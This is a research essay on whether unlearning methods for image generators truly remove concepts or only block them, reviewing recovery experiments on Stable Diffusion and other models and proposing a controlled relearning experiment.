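A model that no longer draws lighthouses may have lost the ability, or it may have kept the ability and lost only the usual route to it. The finished pictures can look the same in both cases. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe this difference for text-to-image models. After *removal*, the model is unlikely to produce the concept whatever the input. After *avoidance*, or blocking, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but some other input still might. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for taking out the influence of training data, which is a different requirement.)

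### The unchanged decoder

The noise method leaves the original decoder in place, so anyone who reattached the original encoder would have the original model back.

Nobody has measured how much information about lighthouses the decoder stores. It might store most of the model's information about lantern rooms and white towers, or only a general way of turning vectors into edges and surfaces. In the second case, retraining the encoder could remove most of the class. Methods that train the whole network change the decoder too, but a change in its weights isn't evidence that the information about lighthouses is gone.

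### What the two-pass check tests

Li and colleagues checked the VQ-GAN in two passes. They filled in squares with the unlearned model, then used the original model to generate new surroundings for those squares. CLIP similarity fell only for the forgotten classes, and the other two measures showed the same pattern.

On the forget set, the second-pass pictures had an FID of 29.0 when the original model had filled the square and 156.7 when the unlearned model had filled it. The inception score fell from 28.0 to 7.7. On the retain set, FID hardly changed, from 36.1 to 36.7. So the static in the square contains no trace of the class that the original model can use.

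This is a good test of the output, but it doesn't test the weights. A program could contain the whole original model and a rule that replaces the square with static whenever the scene belongs to a forgotten class. That program would pass the two-pass check perfectly without having forgotten anything.

### Filling in a concept from its surroundings

Lu and colleagues tested the weights more directly by giving unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion a visual hint. They used seven methods to remove ten kinds of object and three art styles. When the prompt named a removed concept, a classifier recognized that concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures.

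The researchers then cut a hole in pictures of each concept and had the models fill it, a task close to center uncropping. The classifier now recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. However, it was given the whole picture, including the original part outside the hole, so pictures with static in the hole might have scored nearly as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison. A more useful measure is the CLIP similarity between the filled area alone and the concept's name. It was 29.5 for the original model and between 22.7 and 26.9 for the unlearned ones, so the fillings had lost some of the concept.

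Lu and colleagues expect a model with no knowledge of a concept to fail at inpainting it. That expectation is too strict for scenes, because the surrounding image can determine much of what belongs in the missing region.

Another of their tests separates the methods better. The original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the unlearned model ran the rest. The removed concept then appeared in 43% of UCE's pictures and in 33% and 38% of those from the two ESD versions. It appeared in 3% of the pictures from STEREO, a method designed to resist attempts at recovery, and in 1% of those from gradient ascent. When the original model ran the first 10 steps, the rate rose to 62% for UCE and 21% for STEREO, but only to 3% for gradient ascent.

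The more thorough methods did more damage to unrelated concepts. Classifier accuracy on those concepts was about 52% for gradient ascent and 53% for STEREO, compared with 70% to 75% for UCE and ESD. A class forgotten through gradient ascent may be hard to recover partly because the method has made the model worse at generating images in general.

### Leftover knowledge or general skill

Xuan and Li used their RUB benchmark to obtain near-original reconstructions of forgotten ImageNet classes from a masked autoencoder that had been unlearned with the noise method. The FID on the forget set was 103 before unlearning, 306 after it, and 110 to 114 under the benchmark's test.

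This shows that the autoencoder could still generate such pictures, but not that the ability came from the forgotten photographs. Xuan and Li had no image-to-image model retrained without those classes to compare it with. Such a model might have done just as well, because a network that has learned to generate fur, grass and metal can generate many things that were not in its training data.

In tests on image classifiers, retrained models stayed at 0% accuracy on the forgotten classes, while several unlearned models went back up to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that those unlearned classifiers kept some knowledge of the classes, but it doesn't carry over to generators. A classifier retrained without ships never learns to use the label "ship". Retraining leaves no equivalent output unused in a generator, because it produces pixels, and the same pixels can form a ship or a barn.

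*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested unlearned classifiers with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. One unlearning method had cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% in nine of ten results and 2% in the other. The probe still scored 59% to 91%, so the features still separated the forgotten class from the others. But features learned from other animals may also separate cats from dogs quite well, so the probe's score needs to be compared with its score on a network retrained without the forgotten class.

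An experiment with single images shows how well a diffusion model can restore pictures through general skill alone. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEND*, added noise to CIFAR-10 pictures and had the original model restore them. They scored the results with SSCD, a similarity measure for detecting copies. The ten pictures chosen for forgetting scored 0.54 and 500 test pictures the model had never seen scored 0.52, so by this measure there was almost nothing to forget. Unlearning then lowered the score to between 0.32 and 0.38, well below that of the unseen pictures. However, the unseen pictures came from the same ten classes, so the result doesn't show how well a model restores a class it never saw.

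Unlike the other generator tests, *UNO* compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the forgotten class. It briefly trained both kinds of model on a few examples of that class. An unlearned model that regains the class faster than the retrained one must have had a head start. Every unlearned model regained less than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on CelebA faces. The test was run only once, on small generators, and *UNO* left out ImageNet because training a diffusion transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute. The digit result is also ambiguous, since a model may relearn slowly if it has lost the class or if unlearning has damaged it.

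### When ordinary training brings material back

Further training can bring back forgotten material even when no one is trying to recover it. Leghettas and Püschel made Stable Diffusion forget 48 training images that it had memorized and could reproduce almost exactly. They then continued ordinary training on the retain images. After 100 steps, average similarity to the forgotten images had risen from 0.09 to 0.17 with their own unlearning method and to 0.16 with an older one. Depending on the run, between 1 and 8 of the 48 images came back as copies, meaning that at least one generated picture had a similarity above 0.5.

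Part of the doubling may have come from the retain images used in the new training, and not from anything left in the weights. The original model had generated these images for the same 48 prompts, with the copies left out, and their average similarity to the memorized images was 0.165. A model that only learned to imitate them would end up at about that level. For ten of the prompts, the closest retain image was more than 0.5 similar to the memorized one, so some of the returning copies may also have come from the retain images.

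A forgotten class may return more or less easily than a forgotten memorized image. If a scene generator has forgotten lighthouses, its retain set contains kitchens and deserts but no near-copies of lighthouses, so further training gives the model less material for relearning them. But any lighthouse counts as a return of the class, while a memorized image returns only if the model reproduces one particular arrangement. Classes also share more with their neighbors. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that unlearning methods treat each concept as if it had its own separate region of the network, an assumption that fails wherever the regions overlap. Training on harbors and church towers could therefore strengthen much of what the model uses to generate lighthouses.

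With text prompts, whole classes do come back. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, removed automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion and then trained it on other objects, without trying to restore the three. The table gives the accuracy with which CLIP recognized the forgotten objects when the prompt asked for them:

| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
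|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

SalUn and a related method also ended above 90%, but they had erased much less to begin with. MACE was less stable when it was used to erase 100 celebrities, whose recognition rate rose from 4% to 39%.

EraseDiff's near-total recovery strongly suggests that most of what the model needed to draw the three objects had survived. Stability under further training doesn't prove removal either. UCE barely changed here, yet it did worst when Lu and colleagues had it finish the original model's pictures. UCE redirects the word to a broader concept, and this redirection seems to survive further training while leaving the ability to draw the object intact.

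Suriyakumar and colleagues explain why the forgotten concept returns using a simplified model, in which the noise estimate is a matrix times the noisy picture. Unlearning sets the matrix to zero in the directions that carry the concept. They prove a lower bound on how strongly later training pushes those weights away from zero, and the bound grows with the overlap between the new training and the concept.

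The bound is true, but overlap isn't what causes the pull. Take one direction, "tower", with weight w. Let v be the variance of the new pictures in that direction, with mean zero, and γ the share of the picture's variance that survives the added noise. The slope of the loss is

2w(γv + 1 − γ) − 2√(1 − γ)

At w = 0 this is −2√(1 − γ) for any v. The weight moves because noise covers every direction, and the model has to learn to estimate it in all of them. If the new pictures contain no towers, v is zero and the best weight removes everything in that direction as noise, so the weight changes without bringing the towers back. In this model a concept can return only as far as the new pictures contain it, so it can't explain why automobiles return after training on other objects.

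None of these experiments used a model like Palette, which takes no text prompt and so has no word to redirect. Its noise-trained encoder responds to the surrounding parts of the image. It is an open question whether further training on images of kitchens would change how the encoder responds to a rocky coast.

### An experiment that would settle it

A scene generator needs the comparison from *UNO*, with one more control. The original model has seen more kinds of scene than the retrained one, so an unlearned version of it might learn any new scene faster, whether or not it remembers lighthouses. Classes that no model has seen would reveal this. With Places-365, the experiment could run as follows:

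1. Set aside 15 classes that no model trains on.
2. Train an original image-to-image model on the other 350 classes, and a retrained model on 300 of them, leaving out the 50 to forget.
3. Apply each unlearning method to the original model.
4. Give copies of every model the same short training on 20 photographs from each forgotten class. Train other copies on the 15 unseen classes, and others on retained scenes only.
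5. At regular intervals, have each model fill the centers of new photographs, and run a classifier on the filled squares alone.

The classifier must take only the center square as input, because the surroundings would reveal the class. It also needs training on center squares, and its score on real ones would show the highest rate a model could reach.

These invented figures show how to read the results. Each is the rise, in percentage points, in the share of squares that the classifier assigns to the correct class:

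| Forgotten classes, unlearned / retrained | Unseen classes, unlearned / retrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 15 | 15 / 15 | knowledge of the forgotten classes remained |
| 40 / 15 | 40 / 15 | the unlearned model learns any scene faster |
| 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | no usable knowledge remained |
| 5 / 15 | 5 / 15 | unlearning damaged the model |

A model that outputs static may need many training steps before it draws anything, so the whole curve matters as well as the final score. The copies trained on retained scenes would show whether forgotten classes return without training on them. A planted mark, as in Varshney and Torra's audit, couldn't replace this test, because the model learns the mark separately from the class.

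Researchers should also check whether forgotten content appears when the model completes scenes it was meant to retain. After further training, one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' models drew an automobile when prompted for an airplane.

For the noise method, a smaller experiment could test whether the decoder retains part of the forgotten class. Researchers would freeze the original decoder and the retrained model's decoder, then train a new encoder for each on the same retained scenes and the same few lighthouse photographs. If the original decoder produced convincing lighthouses much sooner than the retrained model's decoder, but had no such lead on the unseen classes, part of the lighthouse class must have survived in the decoder, the half of the network that unlearning never changed.

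Both experiments require training at least two generators from scratch, preferably several times with different random seeds. Using pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, a sixteenth as many pixels as in the standard test, should make the training affordable for a university laboratory.
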